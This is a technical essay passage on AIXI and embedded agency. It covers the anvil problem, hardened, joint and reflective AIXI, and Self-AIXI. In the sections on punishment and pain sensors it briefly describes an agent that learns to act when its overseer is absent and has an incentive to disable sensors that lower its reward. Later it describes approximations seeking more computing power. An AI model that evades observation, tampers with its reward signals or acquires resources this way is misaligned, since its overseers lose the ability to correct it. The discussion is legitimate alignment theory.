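Experience may make AIXI worse at recognising that it can die. Suppose the true environment has a 10% chance of killing AIXI at every step, while a safe environment gives the same percepts in the same proportions but never kills it. Each time AIXI survives a step, the odds on the risky environment fall by a tenth, because survival had a probability of 90% in that environment and 100% in the safe one. If the two start out equally likely, the odds on the risky environment are about one to 194 after 50 steps.

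Martin and colleagues prove that this holds in general. The odds of a risky environment against its safe twin never rise, because only AIXI's death would count in favour of the risky one, and AIXI can't learn from its own death. The odds fall whenever AIXI survives a real risk. If the true environment is computable, AIXI's estimate of its chance of dying, given the actions it takes, falls towards zero however great the true danger is.

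People are in the same position about their own deaths, but they can watch other people die. Bensinger's critic says that he can draw conclusions from this because he considers himself one of a class of similar beings, whereas AIXI does not. The argument is strong for choices, because none of AIXI's hypotheses represents its choices as coming from a machine like the others. AIXI is like Perry before he realised that the spilling sugar was his own. The argument is less convincing for percepts, because a program that copies them from the box's socket will treat that box like any other box an anvil might hit.

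Surviving doesn't lower an agent's estimate of every risk, either. Martin and colleagues describe an environment with two actions, one always safe and the other a jump off a cliff. An agent that thinks the jump might be fatal, and never tries it, receives the same percepts whether or not the jump would kill it. The probability it assigns to dying from a jump can therefore stay high forever.

This is the 20-bit example in reverse. If the two programs differ only in what they predict after the anvil falls, percepts from before the fall can't raise or lower the probability that the anvil is fatal. AIXI's behaviour near the anvil then depends on the weight it initially gave each program and on what it stands to gain.

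### Is it certain to destroy itself?

Cole Wyeth has objected that nobody has argued the anvil problem very rigorously. He says we can't assume that AIXI would learn to protect itself, but this doesn't prove that it will destroy itself. The three faults in AIXI's definition are not in doubt, and they show that AIXI would be wrong about where its choices come from. But an agent with a false belief about itself may still do the right thing. For example, an arm that avoids anvils because it expects its camera to go dark is just as safe as one that knows where its thinking happens.

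Wyeth's later work with Hutter confirms how little anyone has proved. They examine a variant of AIXI that predicts its own actions as well as its percepts. Other researchers had generally assumed that this variant would fail. Wyeth and Hutter prove that it can fail to learn even a very simple environment, but only if its actions are chosen in the worst possible way. They don't know whether it could ever fail like this when it chooses its own actions.

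A proof that AIXI would drop the anvil would have to specify the reference computer, the history and the rewards, and then show that the expected gain from dropping it exceeded the expected loss. For some choices this should be easy. Jan Leike has shown that with a badly chosen reference computer, AIXI can get stuck repeating a single action, regardless of what other actions might bring. The same method could probably produce an AIXI that dropped the anvil immediately, or one that never touched it. Neither design would show what to expect on a more natural machine, and there is no agreement on what makes a machine natural.

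## Could AIXI still learn how its hardware affects it?

AIXI's hypotheses can't represent its choices as the output of a computer, but it might still learn enough about that computer to protect it. In *The Problem with AIXI*, the defender suggests several ways to teach AIXI this, and readers added more in the comments. The critic accepts that AIXI would learn to predict any reading its hardware produced, but disagrees with the defender about how AIXI would use those readings when it planned.

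### A scanner on the memory

The first suggestion is to give AIXI a scanner that reads its transistors. Suppose one memory cell in the box under the arm's table holds a 1 whenever the program has chosen to move left. After a few hundred moves, AIXI will predict that cell's reading perfectly. The defender counts this as a realistic view of the agent's mind and body.

But AIXI will have the relationship backwards. In all its hypotheses, actions come from outside the environment, which responds to them. So it learns that choosing left makes the cell read 1, just as it learned that choosing left makes the arm move left. In fact, the arm moves left because of the cell's contents. More scanning won't correct this, because both accounts predict the same readings unless someone interferes with the cell. One commenter on the dialogue adds that an agent can't test every theory about its own memory,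 because deciding to run a test changes what the memory contains.

Another commenter imagined AIXI discovering a large computer, called BRAIN, whose outputs always match its own. AIXI might suspect that BRAIN's outputs are what affect the world, and test this by making a trivial change to BRAIN when little is at stake. Someone on the critic's side agreed this could happen, but said AIXI would treat BRAIN like any other tool, such as a shovel or a remote-controlled robot. It wouldn't expect any change to BRAIN to stop its own thinking, so it might experiment more freely than someone who believed they were BRAIN. The commenter who proposed BRAIN replied that if AIXI can affect its percepts only through BRAIN, it already has good reason to be careful.

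The two beliefs often lead to the same plan, since "I would lose my only tool" and "I would stop choosing" both imply that the arm will sort no more parts. They lead to different plans if AIXI thinks it might affect the world without the arm. The critic suggests that it might expect to lift things unaided once its clumsy body was gone, and compares this to people who accept that brain damage impairs the mind but believe that death frees it. Past percepts can't rule this out, because the box has never been destroyed.

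A third commenter thinks that AIXI's hypothesis class can represent more than the critic allows. It includes programs in which AIXI's next action has an effect, but a simulated agent inside the box makes all later choices. In such a program, an anvil that lands on the box destroys the simulated agent and lowers the rewards. This is close to the hypothesis that AIXI depends on its hardware. But the simulated agent can only approximate AIXI, and the program has to specify when the handover happens. Specifying a typical step around the millionth takes about 20 bits, so the program incurs much the same penalty as one that stops when the anvil falls.

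### Small punishments

According to the defender, Hutter suggests that a person could watch AIXI and press a reward or punishment button. If AIXI starts to lift the anvil, the person lowers its rewards a little. AIXI can then learn not to lift anvils without understanding death.

The critic answers that some dangers come without warning. It's easy to train a robot never to go near a cliff, but a mountain-rescue robot has to work at the edge, where one wrong movement could destroy it. AIXI would also learn what its trainers consider deadly, which may differ from what is deadly. If it meets a danger they wouldn't recognise, it will correctly predict that nobody will press the button. The defender replies that AIXI generalises extremely well, so after learning that eight things are deadly, it should recognise a ninth. That seems right for dangers that resemble the first eight, but much less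 so for unfamiliar ones.

The punishment also has to be large enough. If the arm loses 3 points for touching the anvil, it will still take a part worth 5 points from underneath. If it has 10,000 steps left and can earn a point on each, its trainers would have to make it expect a penalty of about 10,000 to deter it as strongly as the loss of all those points should. The defender suggests raising the punishments step by step as AIXI approaches the danger, so that it predicts an enormous one at the end. But AIXI may learn that the punishments come only when a hand is near the button. It can then go closer when nobody is there and find that it isn't punished.

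The defender's most extreme idea is to start AIXI in a simulated hell, so that it expects to return there if anything destroys its body. The critic points out that if hell is frightening enough that AIXI never tests this belief, the fear may spread to harmless things. If AIXI does test it, it may discover that the humans only put it in an unpleasant room for a while.

### Identical agents that watch one another

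People learn about death from other people, so some commenters wanted to give AIXI companions. In one proposal, several copies of AIXItl, the computable version, share a room with cameras and mirrors. Each can plug into the others and read their percepts. After a long time together, the copies see an anvil fall on one of them. The others then plug into that copy and read meaningless data.

The objection in the comments is that another copy keeps receiving percepts after one copy dies. The garbage is just a new input. AIXItl also can't fully model its twin, just as it can't fully model itself.

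The proposal is stronger than this objection suggests. Suppose there are four boxes, and the rule "copy the signal at the input socket of box $k$" takes 50 bits, plus 2 bits to say which box. Each agent already needs this rule to predict what it will read from the other three. Applying the rule to its own percepts takes only 2 more bits, while a separate rule for them might take 40. So even before the anvil falls, each agent has reason to believe that its own percepts also come from a box. Once it has read garbage from a crushed twin, it should expect garbage at its own socket if its own box is crushed.

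A rule about how boxes control arms helps each agent predict the other arms, but applying the rule to its own actions saves nothing, because it receives those actions as given. AIXI could therefore learn from the twins where its percepts come from, but not how its choices are produced.

Another commenter proposed running one AIXI on machines in several cities, with shared data. If someone destroys the New York machine, the cameras and robots there stop working. After this has happened in a few cities, AIXI should predict that losing every machine would leave it with no cameras or robots. A critic replied that AIXI would see each machine as only a helpful ally, but an ally that reliably carries out every command is also worth protecting. AIXI can learn from each loss because it survives and sees what follows, although it still has to extrapolate to the loss of the last machine.

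### Safe tampering

The defender also suggests making many small, reversible changes to the hardware while people supervise. For instance, they could stick a magnet to "fuse #32" and let AIXI see its right arm slow down. The critic objects that this can't teach AIXI about tampering with its memory if the tampering makes it forget what happened.

Tampering can provide evidence that scanning can't, because it changes the hardware from outside. But what AIXI learns from tampering with a magnet depends on where the magnet acts. A magnet on a fuse in the arm's wiring acts after the program has chosen and recorded an action. AIXI can compare the recorded action with the camera image and learn that the magnet slows the arm, which is a fact about its body. A magnet beside the processor may change the choice before the program records it. If the choice becomes "left", the program records "left" and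 the camera shows the arm going left. The record matches the image, even if the move was a bad one.

*Unbounded Embedded Agency* (Wyeth, 2025) calls such interference action corruption. Wyeth discusses an example from Nate Soares, a critic of AIXI, in which an agent can take one prize from a box, or all ten if it completes a very long calculation. But the box destroys the prizes if it detects too much heat from the agent. Soares argues that AIXI can't cope with this because it doesn't understand that hardware computes its decisions. Wyeth disagrees, arguing that if the program controls which calculations it runs, it can learn that long ones produce heat, as it learns any other effect of its actions. He thinks the real difficulty arises if the heat makes the hardware carry out decisions that the agent didn't intend.

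Samuel Alexander suggested the simpler case of a robot that cleans up a nuclear disaster site. Radiation in some rooms flips bits in its computer and makes it misbehave. Suppose cleaning a room earns 10 points, but in a radioactive room the robot misbehaves half the time and does 20 points' worth of damage instead, so it loses 5 points per visit on average. An ordinary AIXI would keep valuing each visit at 10 points, however many earlier visits had gone badly, because it would always plan to behave properly on the next one.

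### Two versions of the past

AIXI's definition specifies its behaviour only after histories in which it chose all its own actions, so someone has to specify separately what it should do after a corrupted action. Wyeth and Hutter disagreed for some time about whether AIXI could learn from tampering, until they realised that they were assuming different behaviour after corrupted actions.

In one version, AIXI treats every executed action as its own choice. Wyeth compares this to taking over the controller after watching a friend play a video game badly. The friend's mistakes show what happens after bad moves, but they aren't evidence that the game will interfere with your moves.

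In the other version, AIXI ignores the record of its actions and works out what it would have chosen. If $\pi$ is its rule for choosing an action, with a fixed way of breaking ties, the recomputed action at step $t$ is

$$a^*_t=\pi(a^*_1e_1a^*_2e_2\dots a^*_{t-1}e_{t-1}).$$

AIXI calculates the first action, uses that and the first percept to calculate the second, and so on. Suppose the result is left, left, right, but the camera shows that the arm went left, right, right. AIXI now believes that it chose left at the second step and saw the arm go right. Its hypotheses can explain this mismatch because the picture is a percept. Wyeth calls this version "hardened AIXI", after the practice of hardening electronics against radiation. Recalculating every earlier choice multiplies the running time by about $t$, but it doesn't make AIXI any harder to approximate in principle.

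### Moving the fault into the environment

Wyeth proved a theorem about the hardened version. Let $\mu$ be the true environment, which responds to the executed actions $a$. Let $f(a_i\mid a^*_i,h_i)$ be the probability that the machine executes $a_i$ when the recomputed action is $a^*_i$ and the earlier executed actions and percepts are $h_i$. Combining the two gives a new environment, $\mu_f$, which takes in the recomputed actions, corrupts them and then responds:

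$$\mu_f(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a^*_{1:t})=\sum_{a_{1:t}}\mu(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t})\prod_{i=1}^{t}f(a_i\mid a^*_i,h_i).$$

The theorem is that, for any series of percepts,

$$P(e_{1:t}\mid\text{hardened AIXI in }\mu\text{ with fault }f)=P(e_{1:t}\mid\text{ordinary AIXI in }\mu_f\text{ with no fault}).$$

A hardened AIXI with faulty hardware gets the same results as an ordinary AIXI with perfect hardware in a world that sometimes alters its actions. Suppose a button gives a point 90% of the time when the arm presses it, and a fault blocks half the presses that AIXI chooses. The average reward is the same whether you describe this as a faulty machine and a button that gives a point 90% of the time, or as a perfect machine and a button that gives a point 45% of the time.

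This equation holds even if AIXI can't see what the machine did. To show how AIXI could learn about the fault, Wyeth adds the assumption that each percept shows the executed action, as if AIXI were watching itself in a mirror. Only one series of executed actions then fits the percepts, so the sum has a single term:

$$P(e_{1:t})=\mu(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t})\prod_{i=1}^{t}f(a_i\mid a^*_i,h_i).$$

Each factor $f$ is a prediction about whether the machine will do what AIXI chose. A hypothesis that predicts the mismatches well gains probability. For example, if somebody swaps the wires for left and right, hardened AIXI can learn to move the arm right by choosing left.

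Wyeth interprets the theorem to mean that hardened AIXI deals optimally with any corruption that a program can describe. But the theorem shows only that it does as well as ordinary AIXI would in $\mu_f$, and ordinary AIXI can do very badly with a badly chosen reference computer. The method also requires an intact record of past percepts, since AIXI recomputes its choices from them. If a magnet erased this record, AIXI would have nothing to learn from, so the critic is still right about forgetting.

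### Twenty steps with a magnet

Suppose the arm can move only left or right. A researcher switches on a magnet beside the processor during 20 of 100 steps, at irregular times and in view of the camera. The executed action differs from the recomputed one on exactly those 20 steps.

One hypothesis is "the magnet overrides me", meaning that the arm does the opposite of what AIXI chose whenever the magnet is on. This gives the observed pattern of mismatches a probability of 1. A rival hypothesis is that errors occur at random on 20% of steps, which gives the pattern a probability of

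$$0.2^{20}\times0.8^{80}\approx2^{-72}.$$

The magnet hypothesis therefore gains about 72 bits over random errors. Even if it takes 30 more bits to describe, it is still 42 bits ahead, or favoured by odds of about four trillion to one. The version of AIXI that treats every executed action as its own choice gets no evidence for either hypothesis from the same 100 steps, because it sees no mismatches.

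Hardened AIXI risks learning too much. The box produces the arm's movements whether the magnet is on or off, so AIXI might conclude that its choices never matter. Wyeth thinks it would avoid this mistake because its choices are hard to predict from physics. Suppose its best physical model of the box predicts each of the 80 undisturbed moves with a probability of 90%. The hypothesis that the arm does what AIXI chooses predicts all 80 with certainty, and so gains about 12 bits over the physical model. AIXI will tend to believe that it controls the arm when the magnet is off, and that something else does when the magnet is on.

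### From the magnet to the anvil

The 72 bits are evidence about magnets. No anvil fell during the 100 steps, so the hypotheses "only magnets override me" and "anything that disrupts the circuits in that box overrides me" predict the same results. Both gain the 72 bits, so the ratio of their probabilities doesn't change.

AIXI would have to use its general knowledge of physics to extend the lesson to anvils. Wyeth assumes that engineers first give it plenty of data about the outside world. Once AIXI can model metal and electricity well, it should need few extra bits to describe how the box responds to a magnet, and the same description should cover crushing. The engineers could also tamper with the box in several ways, such as warming it, lowering its voltage or loosening a cable. Suppose a separate rule for each kind of tampering takes 15 bits, while one general rule about damaged circuits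 takes 40. The separate rule is 25 bits shorter after one kind of tampering, but after four kinds the separate rules total 60 bits, so the general rule is 20 bits shorter and about a million times more probable.

AIXI also has to infer that the damage would be permanent. The engineers made only reversible changes during training, so all the interference ended, and AIXI could give some weight to the hypothesis that control always returns. But it doesn't need to be certain that the damage would last. With 10,000 points still to earn, even a 1% chance of losing control for good would make it leave the 5-point part under the anvil alone.

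Learning about corruption also changes how AIXI values the plan in which grabbing a part scrambles the arm's program. The usual planning rule overvalued this plan at 105 points. If hardened AIXI has learned from tampering that the knock from grabbing the part makes the executed presses random, it will expect the correct average of 30 points and leave the part alone.

AIXI still wouldn't infer that the anvil would stop it from choosing. It would expect to go on choosing perfectly, but with an arm that no longer responded. Wyeth accepts that AIXI can't literally believe that its choices depend on its brain. However, this might never change how it behaves. In the test with two power cords, hardened AIXI would have good reason to pull the idle box's cord, so it would pass that test of dependence on hardware even though its account of why the other cord was dangerous would be false.

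### Souls and pain

Hutter doesn't think that AIXI needs a true account of itself. Wyeth reports that Hutter has always insisted that AIXI wouldn't drop the anvil on itself, since people believed in souls for much of history and mostly came to no harm from it. A commenter on the dialogue who had discussed the problem with Hutter says Hutter thinks AIXI would learn about its hardware by watching itself act, as a person sees their hand hold a pen and reads what it writes. The commenter allows that this might not work for the part that produces and stores the actions, which is the part that matters most for the anvil problem.

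People who believe in an afterlife seem to protect their bodies. Another commenter points out that religious people wear helmets where heavy things might fall and go to hospital when they are ill. Wyeth also suggests that human memory may resemble the hardened version of AIXI. We remember percepts, such as seeing our hands move and hearing our own words, but it's unclear whether we also remember the choices behind them. He admits that this argument is far from rigorous.

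Critics reply that pain protects people whatever they believe about the mind. Some people born unable to feel pain have poked themselves in the eye to get a reaction from others and gone blind. Some have walked on an injured foot until it became infected and a surgeon had to amputate it. Others have died after jumping off roofs to impress their friends.

This evidence weakens Hutter's comparison. If people rely on pain to avoid injury, their survival doesn't show that an agent with a false view of its mind would be safe without something similar. But the evidence doesn't show that dualism is dangerous. People who can't feel pain know that their eyes and feet are their own, and a belief that their thinking happened in a soul didn't cause these injuries. Pain also gives little protection against a falling anvil, which would hit before a warning could help. People avoid falling anvils mainly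 by predicting what one would do.

Wyeth suggests that engineers could give AIXI pain. They already have to specify how it gets its rewards, so they could fit the robot with sensors that lower its rewards when its body is at risk. AIXI would receive these signals long before it knew what they meant, and would learn to avoid them as its model of the world improved, without anyone having to define "its body" for it. Wyeth also expects that a sufficiently intelligent agent, focused on its goal and trained through safe tampering, would avoid such injuries even without pain sensors. However, he thinks practical systems would probably need other precautions too.

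Automatic sensors have an advantage over a punishment button, since AIXI can't escape punishment by waiting for the person who presses it to leave the room. But they detect only the dangers their designers thought of. AIXI may also have an incentive to disable the sensors, because a reward-maximiser would score higher without a sensor that only takes points away.

### Better hardware

Wyeth doesn't claim that hardened AIXI solves every problem of being part of the world. The agent can learn about its place in the world by noticing that physical events affect its performance, but perhaps not just by seeing that computers exist. It also seems unable to do anthropic reasoning, which means drawing conclusions from the fact that it exists and from where it finds itself. Wyeth isn't sure whether either limitation would matter in practice.

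A more practical limitation is that a real machine could run only an approximation of AIXI. The theorem assumes that the agent recomputes its past choices exactly, but an approximation's answers may change when it has more time or a faster processor. Suppose an agent with a slow processor chose to turn left yesterday. If it recalculates that decision today on a faster processor and the answer is to turn right, it will treat yesterday's move as corrupted, although nothing interfered with it.

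Such mistakes might lead an agent to seek better hardware. If 30% of the moves it made on a slow processor look corrupted, but only 5% of those since an upgrade do, it could reasonably conclude that faster processors reduce corruption. Wyeth suggests that some approximations of AIXI might seek more computing power for this reason. He hasn't been able to prove it, because the approximation's answers may not stabilize.

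Ideal AIXI has unlimited computing power, so it has no use for an upgrade. The defender in the dialogue suggests rewarding AIXItl for changes that look like improvements. The critic answers that AIXItl would learn which changes make people press the reward button, but would not understand that an upgrade would change its later choices.

An agent may also find it harder to predict the effects of an upgrade than the effects of damage. A chess program that looks ten moves ahead can limit itself to five and count how many more games it loses. To find out what it would play if it looked twenty moves ahead, it would have to do the longer search. It could roughly estimate how much more often it would win by extrapolating from its results at five, eight and ten moves. When a reader raised this difficulty, Wyeth agreed that gains in intelligence may be harder for an agent to understand than losses.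 He considers it an open question whether hardened AIXI could pursue more computing power.

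## Can an agent be designed that includes itself in its model of the world?

Hardened AIXI, which recomputes its past choices and compares them with what its computer did, might protect that computer well. But it would still expect to keep making choices after an anvil crushed the computer. Several researchers have tried to remove this false belief by designing agents that are part of the world they model. This is difficult because the model has to include the agent, which itself contains the model.

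### Fitting a machine inside itself

Demski and Garrabrant write, "An agent can't fit inside its own head." Suppose the box under the arm's table has three bits of memory, which can be in eight states. A complete record of the current state must distinguish all eight, so it takes up all three bits. If the box uses one bit for anything else, such as choosing the arm's next move, the other two can distinguish only four states. A bigger memory doesn't help, because a machine with $n$ bits has $2^n$ states and needs $n$ bits to tell them apart.

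Compression helps only in special cases. If most of the memory holds zeros, a short description can record that. But fewer than $2^{n-9}$ descriptions are $n-10$ bits or shorter, so fewer than one state in 500 has a description that saves ten bits or more.

A program can, however, contain its own complete source code. This one, in the language Python, prints itself exactly:

```
s = 's = %r\nprint(s %% s)'
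print(s % s)
```

The first line stores a template of the whole program, with a gap marked `%r`. The second line prints the template with a quoted copy of the template in the gap. (The `\n` starts a new line, and `%%` prints as a single `%`.) The program doesn't need to store a second copy of itself, because it uses the same text as the template and to fill the gap. A longer program can use the same method to get its own text, then do something more useful than print it, such as look up one of its own rules.

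This doesn't contradict the counting argument, because a program's state includes its source code, which can stay the same while the program runs, and also everything the program has recorded and calculated. The arm's source code might take up a million characters in a memory with room for eight billion. Having its source code also doesn't tell a program what it will do. If the arm's program runs a copy of itself to find out, the copy will run another copy, and so on, and none of them will ever reach a decision.

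A rougher self-model avoids both problems. The arm's program could record that the arm usually picks the heaviest part within reach, takes 0.2 seconds to decide, and slows by 1% for each degree above 60 °C. That takes a few hundred bits and predicts most of what the arm does. Demski and Garrabrant also point out that an agent smaller than its world might know the true laws of physics and the starting conditions, but only be able to approximate their consequences. So a machine can have a shorter, less exact model of itself, though it can't simulate itself exactly while doing anything else.

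### Five dollars or ten

Self-knowledge can make it harder for an agent to choose. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill and cares only about money. Suppose it knows itself well enough to be certain that it will take the $5. To work out what would happen if it took the $10, it divides the probability of taking the $10 and getting a given result by the probability of taking the $10. Both are zero, so the calculation has no answer.

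An agent that reasons by logical proof can do worse. Suppose it knows its own source code and looks for a proof of a statement of the form "if I take the $5 I get $x$, and if I take the $10 I get $y$". If it finds one with $x$ greater than $y$, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10. Let $P$ be the statement "if I take the $5 I get $5, and if I take the $10 I get nothing". If the agent found a proof of $P$, it would take the $5 and get $5, so the first half of $P$ would be true. The second half would also be true, because the agent didn't take the $10, and in logic an "if" statement counts as true when its condition is false.

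A proof of $P$ would therefore make $P$ true, and the agent can prove this about itself. According to Löb's theorem, an agent that can prove that a proof of $P$ would make $P$ true can also prove $P$. So if the agent searches long enough, it finds a proof of $P$ and takes the $5, and thinking for longer won't correct the mistake.

An agent that uses probabilities can at least avoid dividing by zero, as long as it never becomes certain of its next action. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* makes this a formal requirement, called a grain of uncertainty, and notes that one hypothesis in which everything happens at random is enough to meet it. If that hypothesis has a probability of one in 1,000, each of two possible actions has a probability of at least one in 2,000. But the agent may then judge an unlikely action mostly by hypotheses in which the agent behaves strangely, which may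 be a poor guide to the action's effects.

### Predicting actions and percepts together

The most direct way to include AIXI in its own model of the world is to make its hypotheses predict everything in the history, including its actions. Wyeth and Hutter call the resulting agent joint AIXI. If a simulation of the box correctly predicts 100 of the arm's left-or-right choices, AIXI gives it no credit for those predictions, but in joint AIXI it gains 100 bits over a hypothesis that treats each choice as a coin toss. Joint AIXI can therefore gain evidence that the box produces the arm's choices.

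The change also affects planning. Let $w_i$ be the starting weight of hypothesis $i$, and let $\nu_i(ha)$ be the probability it gives to the history $h$ followed by the action $a$. When joint AIXI considers taking $a$, it gives the hypothesis a weight of

$$w_i(ha)=\frac{w_i\,\nu_i(ha)}{\sum_j w_j\,\nu_j(ha)}.$$

Merely considering an action therefore changes how likely joint AIXI takes each hypothesis to be. Suppose it is choosing between a left and a right button, and two hypotheses are equally likely. In one, the box works, the arm presses left 90% of the time, and either button gives a point. In the other, the box is faulty, the arm presses left 10% of the time, and neither button gives a point. If joint AIXI considers pressing left, the probability that the box works rises to 90%. If it considers pressing right, that probability falls to 10%. So it expects 0.9 points from the left button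 and 0.1 from the right, even though the two buttons give the same reward under each hypothesis. Ordinary AIXI would expect 0.5 points from either.

Evidential decision theory treats an agent's own choice as evidence in this way, while causal decision theory counts only the action's effects. The causal answer looks better in this example, since pressing left doesn't repair the box.

Wyeth and Hutter tested whether joint AIXI can learn in about the simplest possible environment, where the agent sends a 0 or a 1 and receives the same digit back as its reward. Ordinary AIXI has to learn this. If a 20-bit program can produce the echo, the probability that AIXI gives to a run of correct echoes never falls below $2^{-20}$, however long the run. If AIXI gave each echo a probability of 99%, the run's probability would reach that limit after about 1,380 steps, so AIXI's confidence has to keep rising.

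Joint AIXI has no such limit. Wyeth and Hutter prove that for some sequences of actions, the probability it assigns to the correct echoes falls towards zero. In these cases it never learns to predict a matching echo, though a person would see the pattern in seconds. This is the worst-case failure mentioned earlier, in which an adversary picks the actions.

Wyeth and Hutter also prove that a small change, normalising joint AIXI's probabilities, solves the problem for every deterministic environment. Its probabilities for the next percept can add up to less than one, as AIXI's can, and normalising divides each by their sum. If joint AIXI gives 0.6 to the correct echo and 0.001 to the wrong one, dividing by 0.601 raises the correct echo to 0.998. After normalising, joint AIXI's probability for the true next percept approaches 1, whatever the actions. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that the result extends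 to environments with random elements, but the question is still open.

The normalised agent learns the echo even on the adversary's sequence, where joint AIXI fails, so joint AIXI can't be giving the wrong digit much probability compared with the right one. The rest of its probability must be missing. If missing probability stands for death, as Martin and colleagues propose, joint AIXI fails because it keeps expecting that it may be about to die. Normalising prevents this by removing the agent's built-in way of expecting death, though the normalised agent could still learn to expect endless percepts with no reward, which would affect its plans in the same way.

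Wyeth and Hutter describe another version that uses the same hypotheses to predict percepts but judges them only on how accurate those predictions are. It can learn anything that ordinary AIXI can. However, a simulation of the box would again get no credit for predicting the arm's choices, and the choices were included to give it that credit.

### An oracle that sometimes tosses a coin

Joint AIXI's predictions can go wrong because its choices, like ordinary AIXI's, are too hard for its own hypotheses to compute. Making these hypotheses, which are programs, more powerful doesn't help by itself. If the programs can consult an oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions no ordinary program can, an agent that plans with them is harder to compute than they are. Modelling that agent requires a stronger oracle, but an agent that plans with the stronger oracle is harder still to compute,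 and so on without end.

Reflective oracles end the infinite regress of an agent modelling itself by answering questions about machines that use the same oracle. Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano introduced them in 2015. The oracle takes a machine, an input and a number $p$. It must answer yes if the machine's probability of printing 1 on that input is above $p$, and no if it is below. If the two are equal, it may answer at random. Ten questions, each halving the range, are enough to find the probability to within 0.001.

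The random answers prevent a paradox. Consider a machine that queries the oracle about whether its own probability of printing 1 is greater than one half, then prints 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the oracle answers yes 70% of the time, the machine prints 1 only 30% of the time, so the oracle should always have answered no. If it always answers no, the machine always prints 1, so it should have answered yes. The oracle is consistent only if it answers yes exactly half the time. The machine then prints 1 with probability one half, the one case where the rules allow a random answer.

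Reflective AIXI is an AIXI-like agent whose hypotheses can all consult a reflective oracle. The agent can also consult the oracle to choose its actions, so it is no harder to compute than its hypotheses. Its hypotheses can therefore include a world that contains an agent exactly like it. The theorem that a Bayesian learner's predictions converge to the truth applies again. The arm's program could then consider a hypothesis that describes the box under the table running that same program, and that correctly predicts the program's choices.

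Wyeth and Hutter think highly of this design, partly because a program can approximate some reflective oracle with guesses that eventually settle on the right answers. Reflective AIXI therefore has an "anytime" algorithm, which gives a choice whenever it is stopped and improves with more time. Nobody has shown that AIXI itself has such an algorithm.

The design has two drawbacks for an agent that needs to know about its hardware. First, in the usual version, the agent's own actions are still an input to its hypotheses. It can understand a neighbouring box that runs the same program, but it gets no evidence that its own choices come from a box. Second, the oracle reassigns the probability that a machine never prints anything. Suppose a machine prints 1 with a probability of 0.3, prints 0 with a probability of 0.5, and otherwise runs forever. The oracle may treat the probability of printing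 1 as any number from 0.3 to 0.5, so the 0.2 that might have stood for death is divided between 1 and 0.

Reflective AIXI also needs unlimited computing power. Demski and Garrabrant point out that such an agent knows every consequence of its beliefs, which no physical machine could. Wyeth and Hutter add that it isn't clear how an agent like this would treat improvements to itself.

### An agent that learns its own habits

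AIXI plans by assuming that it will make the best choice at every later step. Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Predictive Universal AI*, replace this assumption with a prediction. Their agent, Self-AIXI, has two sets of hypotheses. One set covers possible environments, and the other covers possible policies, meaning rules that the agent itself might be following. It updates the environments on its percepts and the policies on its own actions. At each step it takes the action

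$$a=\arg\max_a Q(h,a),$$

where $Q(h,a)$ is the reward it expects if it takes action $a$ now and afterwards behaves as its self-model predicts.

The arm might, for example, have 100 steps left and four buttons, only one of which scores a point. If its self-model starts out predicting random presses, the arm expects about 25 points. It knows which button scores, so it presses that one. After 20 good presses in a row, the random policy looks very unlikely, because it gives such a run a probability of only $4^{-20}$, about one in a trillion. The self-model now predicts good presses, and the arm expects nearly a point from each remaining step. In this way, Self-AIXI makes one small improvement at a time and then learns that it makes such improvements.

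Catt and colleagues prove that Self-AIXI's expected performance approaches AIXI's. Once the self-model predicts the agent's actions accurately, choosing the best action for one step hardly improves on what the self-model already expected. They then show that an agent that can't gain much by changing one step must be close to the best possible. If the average one-step gain is less than $\beta$, and $\gamma$ is the factor by which each step of delay reduces the value of a reward, the shortfall is less than

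$$\frac{\beta}{1-\gamma(1+\alpha)}.$$

The number $\alpha$ measures how much larger the shortfall can become after an unusual action. With $\beta=0.01$, $\gamma=0.9$ and $\alpha=0$, the shortfall is below 0.1, on a scale where the best possible value is 1. With $\alpha=0.1$, the bound on the shortfall rises to 1 and is uninformative.

The proof therefore assumes that unusual actions don't lead to situations that the agent handles much worse. Catt and colleagues conjecture that this holds except in exotic cases, but the 2025 paper on embedded agents reports a proof that it fails for Solomonoff-style predictors, which make AIXI universal. Catt and colleagues' proof also assumes that Self-AIXI's true policy is among the policies it considers. They left open how to guarantee that, but later work has done it with reflective oracles.

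Self-AIXI could handle some kinds of damage better than AIXI. In the earlier example, AIXI values grabbing the part at 105 points, even though the knock would scramble the arm's program. If earlier knocks have each led to a spell of random pressing, Self-AIXI's record of its actions will include those spells. Its self-model can then predict random presses after the next knock, so Self-AIXI can give grabbing the part its correct value of 30. Catt and colleagues don't study such cases, and their theorem assumes that the agent's actions always come from its own rule, so nobody has proved that this would work.

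If nothing has hit the box before, Self-AIXI faces the problem of the 20 extra bits again, because "press the right button" is a shorter policy than "press the right button until something hits the box".

Even after many knocks, Self-AIXI would learn about itself only that it behaves badly after them. It keeps its beliefs about itself separate from its beliefs about the world, and initially assumes that the two are independent. It might learn that a knock loosens the processor in the box, and separately that it chooses poorly after a knock, but have no hypothesis connecting the two.

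Neither AIXI nor Self-AIXI can run in full, but Catt and colleagues compared rough versions of both in five environments. The self-predicting version did better in three and equally well in the other two. This is some evidence that predicting one's own behaviour is a practical way to choose actions, though none of the tests involved damage.

### One program for the agent and its world

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, which researchers at Google and elsewhere published in November 2025, combines joint prediction with hypotheses that can contain the agent. Each hypothesis is a "universe", a single program that produces both the agent's actions and its percepts. The agent's self-model is the part of its prediction that concerns its own next action.

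This arrangement lets the agent describe itself and its world more briefly. Suppose the program in the arm's box takes 1,000 bits to describe. A workshop with a second, identical box takes 1,500 bits, of which 1,000 describe the program in that box. Described separately, the agent and its surroundings take 2,500 bits. A universe that describes the program once and uses it for both boxes might take 1,520. Because shorter hypotheses get more weight, the agent starts out favouring worlds that contain things like itself. The paper defines the similarity between a policy $\pi$ and an environment $\nu$ in a universe $\lambda$ as roughly

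$$K(\pi)+K(\nu)-K(\lambda),$$

where $K$ is the length of the shortest description. In this example the similarity is 980 bits. The paper also proves that a preference for simple universes always links an agent's beliefs about itself to its beliefs about the rest of the world, and that there is no limit to how strong the link can be.

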